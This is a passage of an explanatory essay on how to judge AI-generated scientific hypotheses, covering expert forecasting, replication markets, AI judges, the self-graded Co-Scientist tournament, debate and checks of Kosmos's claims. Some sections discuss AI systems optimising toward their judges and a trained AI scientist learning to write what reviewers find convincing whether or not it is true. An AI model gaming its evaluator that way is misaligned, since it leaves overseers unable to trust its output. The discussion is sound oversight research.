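Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 didn't finish. Nearly all of them had personal reasons, but dropouts can still undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not drops of nearly two points when faithfulness and code quality were so similar, so the AI ideas themselves seem to have been worse than they looked.

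The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many who had only a proposal to judge assumed it would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers rarely asked about missing comparisons or computing costs before there were results to review. Even the novelty score fell by a point for the AI ideas, although carrying out an idea can't make it less new. The first reviewers may have overlooked similar work, or let their general enthusiasm raise the score.

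The most useful figure for somebody choosing what to test is the correlation between ideas' scores before and after testing. For overall scores, it was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from about −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ones. The ratings may therefore have had some value, but there is no sign that they predicted which ideas would succeed.

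### Applying this to slower fields

Si and colleagues could compare opinions with results because each project took only months. The same study with new drugs would require 43 development programmes and more than a decade, so the computer-science study is valuable to people in medicine, who can't quickly run their own. The main mistake it revealed could occur in any field. For example, a reviewer who reads that a drug should reduce liver scarring may assume success and forget to ask whether a safe dose reaches the liver, and this mistake could go unnoticed for years.

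The size of the drop is less likely to carry over. All 43 ideas were new ways of prompting language models, which people can build and improve, while a medical hypothesis is a claim about the body that is either right or wrong. Medical experts can also draw on genetics, animal studies and decades of failed drugs, which may make their first ratings more accurate. The scores after execution were still opinions, though about real results. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and ideas from current systems may hold up better.

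### Forecasting whether results will replicate

There is better evidence that experts can predict whether a published result will replicate, meaning that another team repeats the experiment and gets a similar result. Researchers have collected these predictions through surveys and through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one token if the result replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% should buy at any price below 0.80, so the final price serves as the group's estimate. *Ideometrics* credits this approach to the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed betting on scientific questions in 1990.

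*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined data from four projects that had repeated 103 studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the results were public, researchers answered a survey on each finding and then traded in prediction markets for up to two weeks. A forecast counted as correct if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

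| Project | Findings | Share that replicated | Correct if every finding gets the same answer | Correct, survey | Correct, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 60% | 66% | 73% |

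The fourth column is a demanding baseline because it uses whichever answer turned out to be more common in each project, which nobody knew in advance. The markets beat it in three projects and matched it in the other. The survey did worse than the baseline in the first psychology project. Forecasters were also too optimistic. Market prices implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did.

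The market's lead over the survey comes from only a few findings, and the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.85. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* reports a correlation of 0.935 between market and survey in later forecasts of replication rates. A panel that can't run a market therefore loses little by using a survey.

Newer work supports the general finding. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* summarises a comparison of two ways of collecting forecasts, in which people were "reasonably accurate" at predicting replications. A possible reason for caution is that in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), a simple formula based on the original study's statistics did slightly better than the markets that Gordon and colleagues had analysed, which suggests that much of the useful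 information was already in the published numbers.

People forecasting a replication know that the effect has been found once, and they can see how strong the evidence was. A panel judging a new hypothesis, such as an untested treatment, has no earlier result to go on, so its accuracy will probably be below 73%. The findings also came from the social sciences, and *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, which concerns biomedical experiments, warns that the features that predict replication may differ between fields.

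When most hypotheses are false, even a panel with 73% accuracy can approve more false ones than true ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 new hypotheses are true, and the panel correctly classifies 73% of the true ones and 73% of the false ones. It would approve about 7 true hypotheses and 24 false ones. Testing only the approved hypotheses would raise a laboratory's success rate from 10% to about 23%, but most of its tests would still fail.

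### Rewarding forecasts when no result is due

Markets can't pay out until the answer is known, and *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) identifies this as a severe limit on their use for scientific problems. In the earlier example about fibre and enlarged hearts, traders would have to wait until the end of 2036, and there is a 90% chance that nobody will have completed a trial by then.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing result:

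1. Divide the forecasters into two panels that can't communicate.
2. Ask each person to predict the other panel's median forecast of the chance that the treatment works.
3. Pay people according to how close they come.

Suppose the other panel's median is 20%. Somebody who predicted 25% has a squared error of 0.0025, while somebody who predicted 60% has a squared error of 0.16 and earns less. Forecasters can't see the other panel's predictions, but they know its members have the same evidence and incentive. Their best strategy is usually to estimate the true probability from the evidence, since careful people on the other panel will probably do the same.

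The method fails when the panels share an error. Suppose both panels accept a mistaken theory and put the chance at 60%, but one member knows about an unpublished experiment that failed and privately thinks the chance is 10%. Predicting 60% would earn this person full payment, while an honest answer of 10% would have a squared error of 0.25 and earn less. The scoring rule therefore rewards this person for hiding the most important evidence, and the close agreement between the panels makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

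Organisers can let everyone share evidence with both panels before forecasting begins. They can also include some questions that will be answered soon, for example by cell-culture tests, and pay forecasters for accuracy on those. These steps help only if somebody knows about the error.

*Eliciting health beliefs* describes an alternative called Bayesian Truth Serum. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of a panel say a drug will fail and the group expected only 15% to say so, those who said "fail" get the bonus. This can reward a well-informed minority, but it relies on large groups and strong assumptions about what people believe, and the extra question makes the task harder. It also can't correct an error that everybody shares.

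### Calibrating raters on hidden answers

A more direct check is to include hypotheses with known answers and see how well the raters do on them.

1. Collect about 40 hypotheses that somebody has already tested. Unpublished results are best, because few raters will know them. Include failures in about the proportion expected among the new hypotheses.
2. Choose only well-settled answers. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether an effect is real. A rater who disagrees with such an answer may be right.
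3. Rewrite these hypotheses in the same format as the new ones and mix them in, without revealing which they are. Afterwards, ask the raters whether they recognised any, and exclude those from their scores.
4. Ask for the probability of a specific result, as a percentage.
5. Compare each rater's percentages with what happened.

Suppose a rater gives these answers for 40 hidden hypotheses, of which 10 succeeded:

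| Rater's forecast | Hypotheses | Number that succeeded | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 20% | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The rater's Brier score is 0.23, which beats the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Beating 0.25 can be hard. According to the Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*, none of the ten teams that competed to predict replications in the first round did so. But always answering 25%, the overall success rate here, would give 0.19, so the rater's percentages are less accurate than giving every hypothesis that same 25%.

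Hypotheses with higher forecasts succeeded more often, so the rater has useful knowledge. The main problem is overconfidence, which the organisers can correct by reading "80%" as 40%, "50%" as 30% and "20%" as 15%. The Brier score then falls to 0.18, slightly better than forecasting the overall success rate for every hypothesis. This probably overstates the improvement, because the correction was worked out from the same 40 answers. With only ten hypotheses in the top row, the true success rate there could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. It is safer to combine several raters' forecasts, work out the correction on half of the hidden hypotheses and test it on the other half.

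The correction applies only to hypotheses like those in the hidden set. A rater who forecasts cell-culture results accurately may still be too hopeful about clinical trials, so the hidden set should also include completed trials. The hidden hypotheses may also be better than the new ones, because somebody thought each of them worth testing. If 25% of the hidden hypotheses are true but only 5% of the new ones are, the same rater's "80%" should count as about 10%, not 40%.

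## Using AI to help people check claims

Eight experts need a week or two to rate 50 hypotheses, and a single user of Co-Scientist could collect more than 50 in a month. An AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks hypotheses in place of a human expert, can rate all 50 in minutes. A more modest use of AI is to help a person check a claim, for example by tracing its citations, rerunning its analysis or arguing against it.

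A judge's score is useful only if the judge's earlier scores turned out to be right. Help with checking is easier to trust because if a system flags a cited paper as contradicting the hypothesis, anyone can check the paper.

### How closely AI judges match experts

Bao and colleagues collected scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses, then gave the same rating scales to three language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. None of the models' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Deep Research came closest, and the models matched the scientists best on probability.

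That is a low figure, but experts don't agree closely with one another either. The correlation between two conference reviewers was about 0.34. If scientists rating hypotheses agree to the same degree, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a huge panel would correlate at only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.34) with any one scientist. By this rough standard, the best judge agreed with a scientist about as well as a second scientist would have.

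More worryingly, the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. Such scores are little help to a laboratory that has to discard 47 of its 50 hypotheses.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists in the survey rated only AI hypotheses, so we can't tell from their answers how much of this gap is a mistake. In the study by Si and colleagues, human reviewers also gave AI ideas higher novelty scores, before anyone had carried the ideas out. Some of the gap may therefore come from the way AI systems write, which can impress people too. In *IdeaTaste*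 (2026), blinded experts compared AI proposals on computing topics with human papers. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a judge that responds to presentation would miss most of the difference.

A developer can instead train a judge on experts' choices. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs, each showing which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. They used these pairs to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, as a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each item a score. They fitted the scores to the pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the share of new pairs in which each judge picked the scientist's preferred hypothesis.

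| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Deep Research's scores below 50% probably reflect ties, since a judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 hasn't picked either. Language models did better, at 53% to 61%, when Bao and colleagues asked them to compare two hypotheses directly. But the models' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning.

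The trained models also beat the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, though the comparison slightly favors the models. The same scientist judged both hypotheses in each pair, so that scientist's harshness or leniency applied equally to both, whereas different people had reviewed the two conference papers in each pair. Even so, the trained models are inexpensive judges that predict biologists' preferences fairly well, which none of the ready-made models did.

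### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

A test that scores AI judges by their agreement with a panel can rank a judge that copies the panel's mistakes above one that makes none. The panel described earlier, with 73% accuracy, approved about 7 of the 10 true hypotheses in a set of 100, along with 24 false ones. An AI judge that copied the panel would score 100% for agreement while approving the same 24 false hypotheses. A perfect judge would approve only the 10 true ones and score 73%, because it would disagree with the panel wherever the panel was wrong.

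Most tests of AI judges measure agreement with people's opinions because no other answers are available. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the answers. These scores are better than opinions about a bare idea because the reviewers had read the finished paper. However, they are still opinions, and they may reflect poor execution of a good plan, which an AI judge can't detect from the proposal alone.

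For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

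Judging by their scores, researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

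On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Discussion helped the researchers, who had agreed on only 53% of preferences beforehand, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the preferences held with strong confidence, and on 77% once pairs with similar scores were excluded. Some early disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

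TASTE shows that current models don't match experienced researchers' preferences, but nobody carried out the proposals in its 92 pairs to see which were better. Nobody tested Bao and colleagues' hypotheses either, so a reward model that predicts scientists' ratings also reproduces the scientists' mistakes. HindSight did use later papers to determine which system was better, and the AI judge could not distinguish the better system from the worse one.

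### When a system grades itself

Some AI scientists have a judge inside them. Co-Scientist holds a tournament in which one agent compares two hypotheses at a time through a simulated debate and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a type of score from chess that rises with a win and falls with a loss. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

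A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, on a different scale.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports these ratings for 203 research goals. The team divided each run into ten equal periods and found that ratings rose from earlier to later hypotheses, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 harder goals set by seven biomedical experts, the team also entered the experts' best guesses and other AI models' answers in the tournament. Co-Scientist eventually rated its own hypotheses above the others.

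A rising rating shows that the system is producing hypotheses that its ranking agent ranks higher. The paper points out that the rating is not a direct target, but the agents that write new hypotheses receive feedback on what won and lost. The rating would therefore rise whether the hypotheses were getting better or just closer to what the ranking agent ranks highly. The experts' guesses may also have been at a disadvantage, given that Bao and colleagues' judges favoured AI writing.

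The Co-Scientist team also asked outside experts to assess hypotheses for 11 biomedical problems without knowing which AI system had written them. The experts preferred Co-Scientist overall and gave it the highest ratings for novelty and impact. Using outside experts avoids the problem of self-grading, though 11 problems is a small number. Neither rating measured whether a hypothesis was likely to be true.

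A developer could test the tournament more directly by adding hypotheses that a laboratory has already confirmed or refuted in unpublished work. If the confirmed ones don't rank above the refuted ones, a higher Elo rating is no reason to run an experiment.

### Models that forecast experimental results

Other researchers have asked models to predict results rather than give opinions. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced BrainBench, a test in which test-takers see two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and pick the real one. Language models were right 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%.

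This was an early sign that models can pick up patterns in a field that its experts miss, but choosing between two abstracts is an easy kind of forecasting. Whoever wrote the abstract knew the result when describing the background and methods, so the wording may contain hints. The test also narrowed the possible results to two. A laboratory with a new hypothesis has neither the hints nor a list of two results to choose from.

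Newer tests are harder. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, human experts predicted the outcome correctly about 20% of the time, and some models did marginally better. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly, and the models couldn't. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5% of those they considered least predictable. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' confident forecasts and run experiments for the rest, but it wouldn't know which of the models' forecasts to use.

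In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh biological evidence. They assembled 96,000 cases from studies of how drugs change gene activity, experiments that disable genes, and searches for genetic variants linked to human traits. In each case, a model read a series of published results and gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. Without extra training, the models got about the same Brier scores as they would have by always answering with the overall share of true hypotheses.

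The models were consistently underconfident, which may be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. If a model gives true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, testers can correct its percentages as they would an overconfident rater's.

Igoe and colleagues also used the Bayes factor to measure how much each result changed a model's probability estimate. The Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If a model's estimate rises from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), the factor is 3. A biologist may struggle to judge whether 25% is right, but can often judge whether one small cell experiment should have tripled the odds.

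Training a model on real outcomes can help considerably. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a small model that learned to predict which of two computing ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77% with training, and it could beat much larger models. Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and the gain in forecasting skill may be smaller than it looks.

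The size of an effect can be harder to predict than its direction. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as real people, but the size of the effects could be wrong. They recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test. The simulations would be less useful for a hypothesis that specifies an effect of at least 5%, like the one about fibre and the heart.

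### Taking one hypothesis apart

That hypothesis is a good test of the other use of AI, which is to assist a person who does the judging. It predicts that added fibre will shrink an enlarged left ventricle in people with type 2 diabetes by raising the hormone adiponectin. Its record listed a 15% chance that a trial would confirm it.

The first method is decomposition, which means splitting a claim into parts that are easier to check. An AI system can list the parts and collect the material for each, and a person then checks each part.

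| Question | How to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited papers exist and report what the hypothesis needs? | Open each one at the relevant passage | Today |
| Did the fibre study give people fibre, or only compare people with different diets? | Read its methods | Today |
| Are its statistics correct? | Recalculate them, or rerun the analysis if the data are public | Today |
| Are the parts consistent with one another? | Compare the rise in adiponectin from fibre with the level that protected heart cells | Today |
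| Do people with naturally high adiponectin have smaller left ventricles? | Analyse existing scans and blood samples | Weeks, if the data exist |
| Does a result in heart cells carry over to patients? | Ask specialists, who may disagree | Today, but only as a judgement |
| Does added fibre shrink the left ventricle in these patients? | Run a trial | Years |

The second method is critique, in which a person gives the list and the papers to another model and asks for the most serious error in each part, with the exact passage that shows it. In an invented example, the critique is that fibre raised adiponectin by 20%, but the heart cells responded only at ten times the normal level. The person can check both numbers in the two papers in a few minutes, while finding the mismatch unaided might have taken a day.

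A person who looks at the passage will see if the AI critic has invented an error, but nobody will notice an error it misses. It is worth planting errors in similar arguments beforehand and counting how many the critic finds.

An AI critic should also be able to check claims against external information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes evidence that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Nearly all the newer systems in the survey check their work against external information, such as retrieved documents or the result of running code. When the Co-Scientist team tested the parts of their system, they likewise found that giving the reviewing agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. Using a critic from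 a different developer is also a sensible precaution, since it is less likely to share the first model's mistakes.

The third method is debate. One model would argue to a human judge that a trial would confirm the fibre hypothesis, and another would argue that it would not. The sceptic might open with the tenfold mismatch. The defender might reply that a smaller rise could be enough over a whole year, and cite a mouse study in which it was. The sceptic could then point out that those mice were young and healthy. The judge then only has to look up which mice the researchers used and decide whether that matters, rather than assess the whole literature on adiponectin.

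Debate works if a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can point to the flaw. A 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues provides some evidence that it is. Language models debated questions about stories that the human judges hadn't read, and the judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. But the debaters could quote the stories, which contained the answers. When a hypothesis depends on a trial that nobody has run, there is no result to quote. Once the sceptic and the defender have used up the published evidence, the judge can only go by who seemed to argue better.

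Debate is also largely untried outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in its regular work.

A rough calculation shows how much all this checking can achieve. Suppose that 90% of true hypotheses and 60% of false ones pass every check that people can make today. False ones pass so often because a wrong idea can have accurate citations and correct statistics. If the fibre hypothesis passes, its probability rises from 15% to:

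(0.15 × 0.9) ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.6) = 21%

Checks like these are much better at removing bad hypotheses than at confirming good ones. If a hypothesis has a 15% probability of being true and fails the check, that probability drops to 4%. If a laboratory checked 50 such hypotheses, about 18 would fail and 32 would pass, but roughly four in five of those that passed would still be false.

### What people found when they checked Kosmos

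Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, reads papers, analyses data and writes reports with a source for each statement. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports. Overall, 79% were accurate, but accuracy varied considerably by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
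| Findings from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 57.9% |

The last figure comes from only about 20 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Still, as the fibre example would lead us to expect, Kosmos did best on statements that a person can check by rerunning code or opening a paper, and worst on interpretation, which is where a new hypothesis comes from. Finding that ten citations in a report are correct is therefore not a good reason to trust its conclusion.

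In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology without running new experiments. They had no connection with Kosmos's developer. They used a null model, which shows what results would look like if the hypothesis were false. For each claim about particular genes, they repeated the analysis with thousands of random genes or sets of genes and counted how many did at least as well.

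| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53 | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 76% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns certain genes down | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns other genes up | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.4% |
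| A score from 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% |

Kosmos presented the two claims about OGT and CDO1 as one hypothesis. Concordance is the share of patient pairs that the 12-gene score puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the CDO1 claim well supported and the DNA repair claim false. They called the 12-gene score uncertain because 37% of random scores did at least as well on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk.

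Two of these verdicts seem too firm. With four cell lines, even a perfect ranking would turn up by chance one time in 12, so the data could hardly have supported the claim about DNA repair even if it were true. "Not supported" would be more accurate than "false". The verdict on CDO1 seems too favourable. Kosmos had already analysed the same data, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge, and may have chosen CDO1 because its correlation there was high. Anyone who searched about 250 random genes would expect to find a correlation that strong by chance. The claim should be tested in new cell lines before anyone calls it a discovery.

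The exercise was still worthwhile because two people with public data and some code found that two of the four claims did no better than random genes. Kosmos had presented one of these, the DNA-repair claim, as an interesting discovery.

### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that decomposing a hard question into parts that are meant to be easy will still leave some of the parts hard. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many developers hope AI agents will do much of this research.

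Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a more advanced system. Whether a result in heart cells carries over to patients is a similar question. A person could split it into smaller questions, such as whether the cells came from adults and whether they respond to the hormone as a whole heart does. Each answer would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much it matters. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

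They also argue that people may combine the parts wrongly. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, where one false step is enough to reject the argument. The evidence for a medical hypothesis is usually a collection of uncertain findings, and several may be wrong for the same reason. Ten studies of adiponectin might all have used the same faulty blood test. The model that proposed the hypothesis, the critic and both debaters might also have learned the same mistaken theory from the same textbooks. Their four approvals would then be much weaker evidence than four independent ones, and people might not know that the models share the error.

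Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. This is a reason to be cautious about Bao and colleagues' reward model. It may be a reasonable guide to hypotheses written without it. But if a developer trained an AI scientist to score well on it, the system would learn to write whatever biologists find convincing, whether or not it is true.

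The argument is less alarming for medicine than for alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most sciences later work corrects earlier errors, while a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. A false claim about fibre will eventually fail in a trial, but other researchers and AI systems may spend years building on it first.

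### The best case for trusting AI more

People already choose experiments by asking experts who often disagree, so an AI checker could be an improvement without being perfect. On some tasks with measurable results, AI already has better judgement than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The participants decided which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, while the same AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

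For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time a model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved much more slowly.

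This result seems to conflict with TASTE's, since models did well at choosing experiments that worked but poorly at matching researchers' opinions of proposals. Perhaps those opinions were a poor guide to which proposals would work. But the tests also differed in the feedback models received. In TasteVal, a model that chose badly could look at the result and try something else, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback. TASTE's models had one attempt and no results to learn from. A model judging whether to start a five-year medical trial would be in the same position.

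Optimists can answer that developers should train judges on quick results and then use them to judge slow ones. The small model that reached 77% on computing ideas learned from measured outcomes rather than people's approval, and Igoe and colleagues' 96,000 cases could provide similar training in biology. A judge might become better than the people who teach it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* concerns a version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one. A good student can learn the underlying pattern without copying every mistake if its teacher's errors are random, but it will probably learn a false theory that all its teachers share.

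This plan seems reasonable for predicting cell experiments, where a developer can find out within months whether it has worked. It is much less certain that a judge trained on cells would predict patients' outcomes well. Testers need about 190 pairs of treatments with known results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that picks the better treatment 60% of the time from one that guesses. A large automated laboratory could produce that many pairs from cell cultures in a year. For large clinical trials, testers would have to wait for new results or use past ones, which may be in a current model's training data.

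## Testing selected hypotheses in the laboratory

A laboratory that began with 50 hypotheses from an AI system and rejected 18 after checking them has 32 left, but can test only three. Most laboratories would choose the three their experts like best. That is a sensible way to look for a useful drug, but it reveals little about the system, because nobody finds out how the other candidates would have done or whether another source of ideas would have done better. If the same system will supply another 50 next month, the laboratory also needs to know how much to trust it. It can find out from the same kind of experiments by choosing some of the candidates differently.

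### Hit rate and enrichment

The hit rate is the share of tested hypotheses that pass a given laboratory test. By itself it can't show whether a system is any good, because some tests are easy to pass. Many drugs will kill cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. The laboratory therefore needs a comparison group that goes through the same test:

hit rate = candidates that pass ÷ candidates tested

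enrichment = hit rate of the system's candidates ÷ hit rate of the comparison group

An enrichment of 1 means that the system did no better than the comparison group. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 drugs and divides them into five groups of 20, with these invented results:

| Group of 20 drugs | Hits | Hit rate | Enrichment of the top group over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the system's ranking | 8 | 40% | – |
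| Bottom of the system's ranking | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| Random draw from every drug the system could have proposed | 2 | 10% | 4 |
| Experts' own choices, made without the system | 6 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Experts' choices from the system's list | 10 | 50% | 0.8 |

Comparing the system's top-ranked hypotheses with a random draw shows whether the system does better than chance, and comparing them with its lowest-ranked hypotheses shows whether the ranking predicts test results. Comparing them with hypotheses the experts chose on their own shows whether the laboratory needs the system, and comparing them with those the experts chose from the system's list shows how much the experts add.

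Twenty drugs per group is enough to detect only the largest of these differences. If the system were no better than a random draw, its top group would get at least eight of the ten hits in the two groups about 3% of the time. If it were as good as the experts working alone, it would get at least eight of their combined 14 hits 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a true hit rate of 40% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would need about 360 drugs in each group. To tell 30% from 10%, it would need about 62.

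Few laboratories can run that many tests by hand. A laboratory that can run a dozen a year could reserve three of them for randomly chosen candidates. It could then add up the results over several years, though the AI system may change in that time, or pool them with results from other laboratories.

The way the laboratory runs the test matters as much as the choice of groups:

1. Before the first experiment, write down every candidate and the result that will count as a pass, including the dose and the type of cell.
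2. Replace the drugs' names with codes, so that the people who run and analyse the experiment can't tell which group a drug came from.
3. Test all the groups together, alongside a drug that is known to work and a dose of plain solvent.
4. Report every candidate on the list, including any that wouldn't dissolve or never arrived.

Laboratories need codes because people make many small decisions during an experiment, such as which blurred images to discard and whether to repeat a disappointing run. They also need to report every result, because some useless drugs pass by luck. If a laboratory tests 40 useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of passing, about two will pass, and a paper that described only those two would make the system look perfect.

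### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes using the AI system to search 2,300 approved drugs for possible treatments for 34 types of cancer. The laboratory tests focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, favouring drugs that might act on several disease pathways at once and had some earlier laboratory evidence behind them. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the number of living leukaemia cells. The other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect.

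The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried to repurpose for this leukaemia and that had no preclinical evidence of working against it. This time experts gave the system no feedback while it worked. They chose three candidates from its ranked list, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the leukaemia cells.

With so few drugs, the hit rates are very uncertain. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the range of true hit rates that would fit a result. If p is the observed hit rate, n is the number tested and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

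(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives 23% to 88% for three out of five, and 6% to 79% for one out of three. The novel candidates may well have been harder to get right, but these results can't show it.

Even those wide ranges don't measure the hit rate of Co-Scientist's full list. The formula assumes that the tested drugs were a random sample, but the oncologists didn't choose them at random. At best, the range of 23% to 88% estimates the hit rate for drugs that these oncologists would pick from such a list. Of the 30 drugs on the list, we know that three were hits and two failed. The other 25 have no result, so the number of hits could be from three to 28, or 10% to 93% of the list.

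The team could have estimated how much the oncologists contributed by also testing some of the remaining 25 at random. If ten such tests had produced two hits, the 25 would contain about five at that rate, and the whole list about eight, for a hit rate of 27%. The estimate would be the difference between that rate and the oncologists' 60%.

The number of ordinary drugs that would pass the same test is also missing. The table shows what three hits out of five would mean under different assumptions.

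| Share of all 2,300 drugs that would pass | Enrichment | Chance that five random drugs include at least three hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 3 | 6% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 32% |

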